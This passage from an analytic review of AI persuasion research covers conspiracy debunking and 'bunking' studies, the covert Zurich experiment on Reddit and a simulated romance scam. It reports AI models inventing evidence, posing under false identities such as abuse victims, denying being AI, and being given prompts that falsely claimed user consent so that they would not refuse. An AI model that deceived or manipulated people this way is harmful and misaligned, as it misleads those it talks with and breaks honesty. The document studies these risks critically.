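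Some participants talked with a Google Gemini model that tried to debunk their theory. Others read a fact sheet with 15 sourced points about the event, and a control group debated the model on whether cats or dogs make better companions. The debunking conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment compared with the control group, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points compared with the fact sheet.

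The fact sheet therefore did only about one point better than an argument about pets. This suggests that people need facts that respond to their own reasons for believing, which doesn't contradict *Just the Facts*. The two formats also differed in length and in how much attention they required, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tailoring.

Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on logic and evidence than it had in conversations about older theories. The share of its sentences that used them was 9.7 percentage points lower, and the share that stressed how much remained unknown was 7.2 points higher. More information was available after the Kirk killing, and the model argued much as it had about older theories. In 34 of those conversations, its replies included the false claim that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because the killing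 was more recent than its training data.

Dropout was a bigger problem here. In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit the debunking conversation, compared with three in the control group and none in the fact-sheet group. The researchers counted the beliefs of those who quit as unchanged. A harsher correction assumes that they were the people whose beliefs the conversation would have changed least. With that correction, the conversation's advantage over the fact sheet was no longer distinguishable from zero in the Trump experiment, but the Kirk results held.

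The team also asked whether debunking one theory protects people against the next. Two months after the first experiment, the police found a gunman hiding on Trump's property. Of the returning participants, those who had talked with the debunking model had about half the odds of saying that the truth would be hidden from most people. But after the Kirk experiment, the team found no such effect on beliefs about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan (a difference of 0.5 points, interval −3.3 to 2.4). The Kirk result deserves more weight because the team had preregistered the experiment and it had more than three times as many returning believers, so any protection against later theories remains unproven.

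These experiments raise a difficulty that experiments on old theories don't, because the model was told to argue against every theory about a recent event, and a few of those theories may turn out to be true. Costello and colleagues say one would hope debunking fails in such cases, at least where evidence of the real conspiracy exists. Such evidence often doesn't exist in the first days after an event.

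### Correct answers without lasting skill

Giving up one false belief may not make a person better at spotting another. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake. In each of three sessions, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a GPT-4o chatbot that tried to steer them to the right answer, judged them again, and then judged new items without help.

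People's accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points with the chatbot. When they then judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, and nearly all of the decline came from fake items. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people talked with the chatbot, also fell by 6.8 points over the month, but that change could be due to chance (interval −15.3 to +1.7).

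The study gives good reason to doubt that the conversations taught people to judge news for themselves, but much weaker evidence that they did harm. No group judged news for a month without a chatbot, so boredom or tiredness could explain the decline, and Rani and colleagues themselves mention fatigue at the end of a session. Of 105 people recruited, 38 dropped out or failed attention checks. The gain with the chatbot is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use, because the team removed the six of 55 items that the system misclassified in testing.

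The participants judged news photographs, not conspiracy theories, but the result fits the Kirk follow-up, in which the effect on one belief did not reliably carry over to the next.

### The same method in reverse

If facts persuade people, a model might be more persuasive when it argues for the truth, because true claims have more and better evidence behind them. But a model that is allowed to invent evidence can make up whatever would be most convincing, and a reader can't easily check it during a conversation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested these possibilities in four studies with 3,996 Americans.

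Each participant named a conspiracy theory that they were unsure about. The researchers kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100, so that the same kind of person could become either more or less convinced. Comparing committed believers with committed sceptics would have mixed the effect of the arguments with other differences between the groups. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

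A computer randomly assigned participants to a model that argued either for or against the theory. In the first study, the model was a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points (interval 12.2 to 15.1) when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points (10.1 to 14.1) when it argued against. The 1.5-point difference in size could easily be due to chance. Removing the safeguards mattered little, since the standard GPT-4o argued for the theories just as readily in the second study and was about as effective.

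| Model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

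Except in the third row, the instructions allowed the models to invent evidence. The last column covers claims that supported the theory and scored below 40 out of 100 in an automated accuracy check. Among the three newer models, Claude had the lowest share of false claims but raised belief the most, while Gemini had the highest share and raised belief the least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this agrees with the political experiments, in which lies were no more persuasive than the truth.

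The studies had no control group that discussed an unrelated topic, because ratings in earlier control groups had hardly changed. That is reasonable, but it makes the comparison between bunking and debunking less exact. If ratings would have drifted down by one point anyway, the true effect of bunking would be one point larger than measured and that of debunking one point smaller. The gap between the two effects in the first study would then be 3.5 points instead of 1.5.

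In the first two studies, participants also rated the model that argued for the theory more highly. They said it gave them more new information (6.2 out of 10 in the first study, against 5.1 for the debunking model), made stronger arguments and was less adversarial. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and in the first study it rose significantly more when the model argued for the theory. People had picked theories they found half-plausible, so they found a model that agreed with them more pleasant than one that told them they were wrong. User satisfaction is therefore a poor sign that a chatbot has been honest.

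### An accuracy instruction and a model that refused

The third study used the standard GPT-4o again, but told it to use only accurate and truthful claims. Bunking raised belief by 4.6 points, about two-thirds less than in the first study and 62% less than the same model achieved without the instruction. Debunking worked about as well as before.

The instruction worked in two ways. In 14.8% of conversations the model did not argue for the theory at all, and often ended up arguing against it as it went through the facts. In those conversations belief fell by 14.4 points. Where it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect. A rough calculation separates the two. If x is the average rise in the conversations where the model complied, then

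0.852 × x + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.6, so x ≈ 7.9

Weaker arguments account for the fall from about 12 points to 7.9, and the model's failure to comply accounts for the further fall to 4.6. The weaker arguments seem to matter slightly more.

The remaining rise shows the limit of a rule about individual claims, since accurate claims could still mislead through selection, for instance by listing suspicious facts without the context that explains them. Philosophers and psychologists call this paltering. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, bunking raised belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three studies.

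The team did not preregister the third study, whose participants were about eleven years younger on average than those in the first two. Debunking had a similar effect in all three studies, which suggests that the samples responded alike, so the difference in bunking probably comes from the instruction. But someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory would leave the instruction out.

Developers can build the restriction into a model. In the fourth study, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 received the same instructions as Claude, Grok and Gemini. It tried to argue for the theory in 21.4% of its conversations, while the other three models complied in 88% to 97% of theirs. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of its conversations and openly declined in 15.6%. People whom GPT-5.2 was told to persuade of a conspiracy theory ended up 14.0 points less convinced of it.

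GPT-5.2 is evidence that a capable model can refuse this kind of request and still debunk well. Its refusals protect the public only to the extent that other developers' models refuse too, because anyone planning a deceptive campaign can choose a model that complies.

### Does truth have an advantage?

Arguing for a conspiracy theory shifted average belief about as much as arguing against it, even when models were free to lie. Large shifts were more common with debunking. In the first study, 16% of people shifted by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

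Some of that gap may come from the scale. Participants started at about 55 on average, which left them more room to fall than to rise. Those who began above 60 could not rise by 40 points, and those who began below 40 could not fall by 40. The average suggests that the first group was larger. The result is consistent with a real advantage for truth, but the limits of the scale make it weaker evidence of one.

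The evidence is better for what people would say in public. In the fourth study, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2. Bunking by Claude or Grok raised the proportion who would post in favour by less than nine points, and neither increase was statistically significant. Bunking by Gemini had no detectable effect.

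This happened even though Claude and Grok had raised belief more than they lowered it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If so, debunkers have an advantage even when their arguments are no better. The posts were hypothetical, though, and people who are anonymous online, or whose friends all believe the theory, may be less cautious.

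The 2024 experiments show that a model can weaken the beliefs of committed believers, but the reverse experiment didn't test whether a model can persuade firm sceptics, because no participant began as one. Persuading somebody who is half-inclined to believe in chemtrails (the theory that aircraft trails contain secret chemicals) is likely to be easier than persuading somebody who finds the idea ridiculous.

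### Consent and correction

Costello and colleagues had to deceive people to run the reverse experiment. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and they had consented beforehand on a form warning that information in the study might not be accurate. The ethics committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology classed the research as exempt from full review. The team measured mock posts rather than real ones so that the study would not lead any participant to spread a conspiracy theory.

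After the final questions, everybody in the bunking groups read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood. They then had a second conversation, in which a new instance of GPT-4o used the transcript of the first to rebut each false claim. Participants in covert experiments without debriefing get no such correction.

The correction more than reversed the increase in belief. In the first study, it lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people 5.8 points below where they started. In the second, it left them 3.2 points below. One participant's confidence that the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the bunking conversation, then fell to 10 after the correction.

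Those figures don't measure how well people recover from being misled in ordinary life. The debriefing combined a rebuttal with an admission that the first chatbot had probably lied, which gives people a strong reason to discard everything it told them. People misled by a real campaign get no such admission.

The researchers took the last rating right after the correction, so they can't rule out that some of the false belief returned later. Psychologists have long found that misinformation can keep influencing people's reasoning after they accept that it was wrong. Bunking had also raised belief in other conspiracy theories that the conversation never mentioned, and the researchers did not measure those beliefs again after the debriefing.

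The protection was also uneven, because only the bunking groups received the corrective conversation in the first three studies. In the first study, 11.8% of the debunking model's claims were false too, because its instructions also allowed it to invent evidence. Some people in the debunking groups therefore left with a more accurate belief about the conspiracy but a few invented reasons for holding it. In the fourth study, the team gave both groups the correction, and the benefit of debunking remained afterward.

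## Experiments on people who did not know they were talking to a machine

Costello's participants knew that their partner was a machine, and the team told them afterwards that it might have lied. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran an experiment on the Reddit forum r/changemyview. Participants did not know that they were arguing with a machine, or that anyone was studying them. In a reply to critics, quoted in Ho's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, the researchers argued that studying consenting participants can't show how people behave when they don't suspect that anyone is trying to persuade them, as would be the case in a real covert campaign.

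### How the Zurich study worked

r/changemyview is a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post opinions for others to argue against, and every direct reply must challenge some part of the opinion. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta". Members therefore expect others to try to persuade them, but they expect those others to be people, because the forum bans undisclosed AI comments.

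The team described its procedure in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with web search, discarded new posts that required knowledge of events after December 2023, which the models might not have had.
2. A computer assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, generic, personalization or community aligned.
3. In the personalization condition, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
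4. Models wrote 16 candidate replies. In the generic condition they saw only the post, and in the personalization condition they also saw the guessed traits. In the community aligned condition, the writer was a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on comments that had won deltas in the past.
5. Another model judged the candidates in a knockout tournament.
6. One of the team's accounts posted the winner after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes.

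A researcher also read every comment to check for harmful content. Ho reports that the team started 34 accounts and that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else. The other 13 kept posting for months.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions for guessing users' traits. The researchers falsely told the model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data" and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy, presumably to keep it from refusing.

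Many of the AI-written comments used invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* published several. In a discussion of sexual violence against men, one account claimed to have been a victim of statutory rape at 15. Another argued against the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* lists others that posed as a surrogate mother, doctors, lawyers and veterans. Posters who gave extra weight to such testimony could not check it, so the study measured persuasion and manipulation together.

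The human review evidently let these claims through. The researchers said none of the comments advocated harmful positions, according to a magazine report copied in the AI Incident Database. But The Decoder found an account arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed.

### Disclosure and its consequences

An ethics committee at the university had reviewed the plan in April 2024 as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. It called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow all the platform's rules. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that this advice was not binding. The researchers nevertheless wrote in their draft that the committee had approved the study. Search Engine Journal reports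 that the forum's moderators also accused them of switching from arguments based on values to personalized ones without a new review.

The team wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after it had finished collecting data. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, call the experiment "discontinued", but by then nobody outside the team could have stopped it. The moderators exchanged messages with the researchers for more than a month, complained to the university and asked it to block publication.

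The university refused to suppress the project, replying that it had produced important insights, that the risks were minimal and that suppression would be disproportionate (quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*). The ethics commission had, however, formally warned the principal investigator.

On 26 April the moderators told the forum what had happened and listed the accounts. Two days later Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said Reddit had banned the accounts and was sending "formal legal demands" to the university and the researchers, but did not say what the demands were. By 29 April the university had told journalists that the researchers had decided of their own accord not to publish. It promised a stricter review process that would include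 consulting online communities before experiments began. Reddit said it had improved its tools for detecting such accounts, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

The researchers first apologised only for breaking the forum's rules and for any disruption. They later offered a "full and deeply felt apology", Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports. Bioethicists objected mainly to the lack of consent. One of them, Samia Hurst, said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that researchers have to tell participants even about low risks.

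It is still unclear who was responsible. According to Swissinfo, the university said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that none of its researchers or students worked on the project while it ran. This is hard to reconcile with the formal warning unless the lead researcher and the principal investigator were different people, and outsiders can't check because the university has named neither. The canton's data protection commissioner was worried about the profiling of users but had not opened a formal investigation, partly because she did not know whether to investigate the university or individuals. Neither the university's internal inquiry nor Reddit's legal demands appear to have led to a published outcome.

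### Which success rate is right

The team withdrew the draft, but Retraction Watch kept a copy, and the press reported the draft's results, which give the share of comments that won a delta.

| Comments by | Share that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models, personalization | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Models, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Models, community aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
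| People | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The Decoder reports the same rates and also gives totals for the whole operation, 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. That is a rate of 7.7%, which is lower than the rate in any of the three conditions. An average can't be lower than every one of its parts, so the two sets of figures must cover different sets of comments.

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1,783 comments | Everything the accounts posted, as The Decoder reports it |
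| 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads | The archive that the moderators released, as Jaidka and Ahmed describe it |
| 1,061 posts | Posts that the draft counts as part of the experiment |
| 478 posts | Those of the 1,061 that nobody later deleted, the basis for the published rates |

The published rates leave out more than half of the posts in the experiment. If the three conditions were about equal in size, their rates average 14.6%, or about 70 deltas on the 478 remaining posts. That leaves 67 deltas for the other 1,305 comments, or about 5%. The models therefore succeeded roughly three times as often in the comments the team analysed as in the ones it left out.

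Such a gap can have ordinary causes. Posters have less opportunity to award a delta if they delete their post or a moderator removes it. Comments from shadow-banned accounts could not win deltas because other users never saw them. The archive seems to include many such comments, since it contains comments by 33 accounts.

The total of 137 deltas fits this explanation. Jaidka and Ahmed cite public reports of 6 to 12 deltas per account. At that rate, all 33 accounts together would have won at least 198, but 137 spread over the 13 surviving accounts is about 10.5 each, which is within the range.

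The other differences are harder to explain. The archive has 251 fewer comments than The Decoder's total. Since it contains almost exactly one comment per thread, the missing ones may be follow-up replies or comments that disappeared before anyone copied them. The archive also covers about 450 more threads than the draft. Some of these may be later threads, since the team wrote the draft while the experiment was "still ongoing". The archive also includes comments from five forums, not only r/changemyview.

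The 14.6% rate is the better estimate of how often a visible comment won a delta when the conversation stayed up, while the 7.7% rate covers all the team's attempts. Which one to compare with the 2.7% rate for people depends on whether the team also dropped deleted posts when it calculated the human rate, which the draft doesn't specify. The models' rate is 5.4 times the human rate by the first measure and 2.8 times by the second. Either way, the models' comments won deltas more often than the average comment by a person.

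### Comparing the models with people

The comparison between the three kinds of AI comment is the most trustworthy part of the study because the team assigned posts to them at random. Personalized comments beat generic ones by 1.2 percentage points. With about 159 posts in each group, the 95% interval for that difference runs from roughly −7 to +10 points, so personalization could have moderately increased persuasion, moderately reduced it or made no difference. The result is consistent with the larger experiments, in which tailoring added little.

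The community aligned replies did about 8 points worse than the generic ones, with an interval that only just excludes zero. Imitating successful comments had also failed to help in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments. But the two Zurich conditions differed in more than training. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) wrote the candidate replies in the generic condition, while a single model wrote them all in the community aligned condition, so the judge there probably had a less varied set to choose from.

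The study did not randomly assign posts to models or people. The human rate covers direct replies by anyone who chose to write one, and it counts a delta awarded anywhere in the thread that followed, which favours people. Other differences favour the models. Each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts, avoided recent events, and usually appeared within about 15 minutes. The team reports that its results held when it adjusted for how quickly comments appeared.

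Having many people reply to a post also lowers the human success rate. If a post attracts 40 direct replies and the poster awards one delta, the average success rate is 2.5%, even though someone changed the poster's mind. This average includes hasty two-line objections, and a careful writer who replied early could do far better.

The team partly addressed this by comparing the models with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalized replies did better than 99.4% of all such users, and better than 98.2% of the "experts" among them, people who had already won at least 30 deltas. This comparison is more demanding than one with the average comment, but those users chose their own discussions, and the rates may not treat deleted posts in the same way. The AI accounts could also claim whatever experience suited the argument, while the users presumably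 had only their own. The researchers wrote that the result approached thresholds that experts associate with existential risk from AI, but 478 posts without a randomized human comparison are limited evidence for such a strong claim.

Deltas are a loose measure. A poster can award one for changing part of a view, and people who post on r/changemyview have already signalled some willingness to do that. The draft gives the example of an ordinary forum discussion in which a poster argued that teachers of high-demand subjects should earn more. The poster gave one delta with thanks for raising "factors that I previously ignored", and another after agreeing that all teachers should be paid well. Neither required giving up the original opinion. Unlike before-and-after ratings, deltas don't distinguish a slight shift from a complete reversal, and how long the changes lasted is unknown.

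Some of the posters may also have been machines. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, forum members asked how the researchers could know that their accounts had been arguing with people. The team had no way to verify this, and its own 13 surviving accounts had passed for members over several months. Bots among the posters could have raised or lowered the models' rate, depending on how readily they awarded deltas.

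The researchers also reported that users never said they suspected that AI had written the comments. This is weak evidence that people can't spot AI text, since nobody asked them whether they suspected it. It does suggest that readers could fail to notice a covert campaign, although Reddit's systems had hidden most of the accounts within two weeks. The company has not explained why.

A field experiment could have supported a firmer comparison. With the forum's agreement, a team could have randomly assigned each new post a comment from a model or from an experienced member, and asked posters for a rating at the beginning and end. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they often help researchers who approach them first. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's data, without experimenting on anyone.

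### What the archive of comments contains

Reddit allowed the moderators to release the comments, so other researchers can at least study what the accounts wrote. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to label all 1,532 comments in the archive for references to identity, appeals to authority, agreement or disagreement, and reasoning that relies on common mental shortcuts.

| Feature | Share of comments |
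|---|---|
| Disagreement with the poster | 93.3% |
| Appeal to outside authority, such as a law or a study | 74.8% |
| Some agreement or concession | 72.6% |
| Appeal to personal experience | 64.7% |
| Any reference to identity | 67.2% |
| – identity of the poster or another group | 46.1% |
| – claimed identity of the commenter | 42.9% |
| Claim of formal credentials | 3.9% |

The shares of comments that disagreed with the poster and that conceded something add up to 165.9%, so at least 65.9% of comments did both. A typical comment granted the poster a point, then contested the rest with a source and a personal story. The accounts seldom claimed formal qualifications and relied much more on personal experience, which readers can't check and are less likely to challenge.

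Models probably invented identities outside the personalization condition too, although The Decoder suggests that the identities came from that condition. In the archive, 42.9% of comments claimed an identity. If each condition produced about a third of the comments, personalized comments could account for at most about 33%.

Jaidka and Ahmed compared these figures with human writing using two earlier studies of the same forum. In those studies, most human counter-arguments contained no appeal to authority, and those that did usually relied on the writer's own experience rather than on outside sources. Agreement and disagreement were about equally common. The AI accounts appealed to authority in nearly every comment, cited outside sources more often than experience, and disagreed much more than they agreed.

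The contrast is large enough that some of it is probably real, but the human comments came from different threads, so the topics and posters may have differed. The AI comments had a median length of 226 words, and a longer comment has more room for any tactic. Jaidka and Ahmed list a comparison with human comments from the same threads as a priority for future work.

The identity labels are also loose. In Jaidka and Ahmed's printed examples, a comment counts as targeting identity because it mentions "Teenagers" in a discussion of mental health diagnoses, or "American tourists" in one about relations between Europe and the United States. Neither mention necessarily appeals to who the poster is. The 67.2% therefore includes comments that merely discuss a social group. The 42.9% that claim an identity for the writer is a better measure of how often the accounts pretended to be someone.

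Jaidka and Ahmed checked the identity labels by reading 100 cases and found no systematic errors. They checked the labels for mental shortcuts more thoroughly. Two human raters judged 400 cases, and the model's labels matched theirs about 95% of the time. They warn that this figure is an upper limit, because they had used the same cases to improve the instructions. The most common shortcut, found in 43.8% of comments, was treating a vivid example as evidence of how often something happens. The abstract emphasizes confirmation bias, the selective use of evidence that supports an existing belief, but this was only the fifth most common of the eight shortcuts, at 24.4%.

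None of this shows which tactics worked. The archive doesn't record the condition or model behind each comment, and Jaidka and Ahmed did not link individual comments to deltas. Even if they had, the effect of a tactic would be hard to separate from the effect of the post, because the models chose their tactics to suit the post. If comments with personal stories had won more deltas, that could be because the stories persuaded people or because the models told stories mainly on topics where posters were already wavering.

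### A romance scam simulated with volunteers

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, also hid from participants that they were talking to a machine, but these participants were volunteers who knew they were in a study. The team simulated part of a romance-baiting scam, in which criminals befriend or court someone by text message for weeks and then steer them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. At one scam compound in Myanmar, 87% of the workers only found targets and built trust through chat, and the team wanted to know whether a model could take over the trust-building.

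The researchers recruited 36 people through the first author's university in India and its networks, and used four of them for a pilot. Ten of the 32 in the main study withdrew, citing lack of time or interest. The remaining 22 texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other an agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

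The volunteers had agreed to join a study of how people form relationships online and to let the researchers keep anonymised logs of their chats. The researchers falsely told them that they would be talking with two people. They did not tell the volunteers that the conversations followed a scammer's playbook or that each partner would try to get something from them on the last day. When the study ended, the researchers revealed that one partner had been a language model and offered to delete volunteers' data on request.

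The paper calls this "authorized deception". Some researchers use that term when participants agree in advance that the study may mislead them, but here it seems to mean that an ethics board approved the deception. The board accepted that the risk was no greater than in everyday online messaging, that telling people beforehand would have defeated the purpose, and that the study could not feasibly be done without deception. The team also screened volunteers for severe distress, kept the conversations platonic, banned links and calls, and had staff read the chats twice a day. The paper reports no harm to anyone.

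The agent had instructions to deny being an AI. It split its messages into short bursts, added typing errors, waited minutes before answering and sent a friendly message after a long silence. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. When the model asked, 46% installed it, compared with 18% when the human partner asked. Volunteers also rated the model higher on an overall trust score (P = 0.007), and the difference was clearest for emotional trust. The model also scored higher on a scale of reliability and a scale of trust in online communication, but those differences were not statistically significant.

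Of 22 people, 46% is about ten and 18% is four, so the gap in compliance rests on six people. Everyone had both partners, so the test depends on the people who complied with only one of them. If all four who installed the human partner's app also installed the model's, then six people complied only with the model and none only with the person. If the partners were equally persuasive, each of those six would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the probability of so one-sided a split in either direction is

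2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03

If one volunteer complied only with the human partner, the split becomes seven to one and the probability rises to 2 × (1 + 8) ÷ 2⁸ = 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. One person's choice can therefore determine whether the result meets the threshold.

The partners also recommended different apps, the person a puzzle app and the model a productivity app, each with its own pretext. Some volunteers may have had more use for the productivity app. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their regular work. Gressel and colleagues point out that the recruits lacked the months of practice that real scammers have, so the study doesn't show that a model would outperform experienced scammers.

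The result is still evidence of what a model can do without writing much. In the expert-persuader experiments, most of the models' lead disappeared when they had to write at human speed and length. This agent aimed for informal messages of 10 to 30 words and replied slowly, yet volunteers sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. Gressel and colleagues credit its attentiveness, and one volunteer called it "a very good listener". Its advantage over the human partners may have come from showing steady interest in the other person, which takes patience and time. A model can do this with many people at once.

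Installing an app on request is a much smaller step than sending money to a stranger. The volunteers knew that a university was running the study, so they had reason to think the request was safe. Posters on r/changemyview had no such reassurance, but they were giving away only a delta. Neither study measured whether an undisclosed model can persuade people to give up something valuable.

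## Persuasion outside paid experiments

The volunteers in the romance-scam study had agreed to keep texting, and in most of the other experiments researchers paid people to read or talk until the end. Outside a study, a voter can close the chat after one line or never open it.

### The argument from attention

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, expects this to limit persuasive AI for the foreseeable future. In his September 2026 essay, he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

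Simon and Altay (2025) make a longer argument about AI and elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. They argue that AI-made misinformation does damage only if AI helps liars more than it helps reliable sources, people see the misinformation, and it changes their minds. They grant the first condition for the sake of argument and call the second "the main bottleneck". Time and attention are limited, and every political message competes with entertainment and other political messages. Misleading material was also cheap and plentiful before AI, so they think demand limits its spread more than supply does. Most people get their political news from a few sources they trust.

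On the third step, Simon and Altay rely mainly on research into campaign advertising. Campaigns spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta advertisements during the 2024 US presidential election. Yet the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising and estimated an average effect of zero on whom Americans voted for in general elections. Another team showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. Simon and Altay also draw on the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who argues that mass persuasion mostly fails when it runs against people's incentives, preferences or values. Mercier allows two exceptions, for sources that people have good reason to trust and for strong arguments.

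The second exception matters here, because a chatbot that can answer objections with evidence may be more like a strong argument than an advertisement. In the 2025 experiments, conversations moved people about 50% more than static messages did. Evidence from conversations also counts against the claim that existing views block persuasion. In the expert-persuader experiments, the models' advantage over human persuaders was largest among people who disagreed at the outset, and in the three-country voter study, chatbots moved supporters of the opposing candidate. Existing views probably matter more earlier, when people decide whether to talk to the chatbot.

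In July 2025, Simon and Altay wrote that models were not necessarily more effective than the best existing messages. The expert-persuader results have since made that claim out of date. The argument about attention holds up better because it doesn't depend on how persuasive a model's arguments are.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues, whose chatbot and video were about equally persuasive on immigration, tried to account for the cost of getting people's attention. They divided the cost of reaching one person by the chance that reaching them changes their mind.

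For advertising, the researchers used YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip, which campaign professionals told them cost about $50 per 1,000 views in the 2024 election cycle, or 5 cents a view. A month after the survey experiment, the video had raised support for the immigration policy by about 5 percentage points. But participants had to watch it and were told to pay careful attention, so the researchers assumed that a real advertisement would have only 1% of that effect, or 0.05 percentage points.

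$0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100 per persuaded voter

The researchers used three paid methods to find people who would talk to the chatbot, and assumed that the full 5-point effect would carry over.

| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, offering $1 for a conversation | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a site where people take surveys for pay | $2.39 | $48 |

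These figures come from the 2025 preprint. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the 2026 journal version gives a range of $48 to $75. A "persuaded voter" here is one more person who supports lower tuition fees for undocumented immigrants five weeks later. The researchers did not measure whether anybody voted differently.

Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation. In the first row, the other $3.63 was spent on getting one person to type something. Getting people's attention therefore made up nearly 99% of the cost, which strongly supports Simon's view that this is the difficult part.

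The comparison with advertising is much shakier, because the researchers assumed that the chatbot would keep its full survey effect in the real world but that advertisements would keep only 1% of theirs. They had asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect an advertisement would keep, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers chose the lowest answer because field experiments usually find tiny effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion.

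| Share of the survey effect that advertisements keep | Cost per persuaded voter by advertising |
|---|---|
| 1% (the researchers' assumption) | $100 |
| 2.1% | $48, the same as the cheapest chatbot |
| 14% (the median expert) | $7 |
| 60% (the highest answer) | under $2 |

No other assumption changes the result as much, and the price of a view has the second-largest effect. According to Google's figures, 1,000 views cost $2.70 to $8.10. At those prices, even an advertisement that kept only 1% of its effect would cost $5 to $16 per persuaded voter.

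Suppose instead that advertisements and chatbots both keep the same share, s, of their survey effects. Advertising then costs $1 ÷ s per persuaded voter, and the chatbot costs $48 ÷ s to $74 ÷ s. The chatbot is 48 to 74 times as expensive whatever s is, because the two had the same effect in the survey and a conversation costs that many times as much as a view.

The discount should be smaller for the chatbot than for advertisements, since somebody who types a reply has at least noticed it, while a viewer may be looking at another screen. But if advertisements keep the median expert's 14%, the cheapest chatbot would need to be almost seven times as persuasive outside the survey as it was inside. Chen and colleagues have a reason to expect it to be less persuasive outside. When they compared transcripts, the people they had recruited through Meta seemed less persuadable, or less willing to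 engage, than those on Prolific.

Smaller choices in the comparison also favour the chatbot. The $53 figure counts all 102 people who typed at least one statement. Counting only the 73 who typed two raises the cost to about $73. One choice, using the 5-point effect from the unusually long video, favours advertising.

The estimate is generous to the chatbot, which is reasonable if the worry is underestimating a threat, but it is poor evidence that chatbots persuade voters at half the price of advertising.

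### Newer models and larger audiences

Three of the same researchers later tested newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025, conversations with four models raised the share of people supporting the immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. On the minimum wage, the models' effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for the advertisement. A technical fault had replaced that advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers used its effect from the earlier study, adjusted for differences between the samples.

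The researchers did not recalculate the cost. If the immigration advantage lasted a month, which they didn't test, the chatbot's cost range would fall from $48–$74 to about $32–$49. The choice of discount changes the cost much more.

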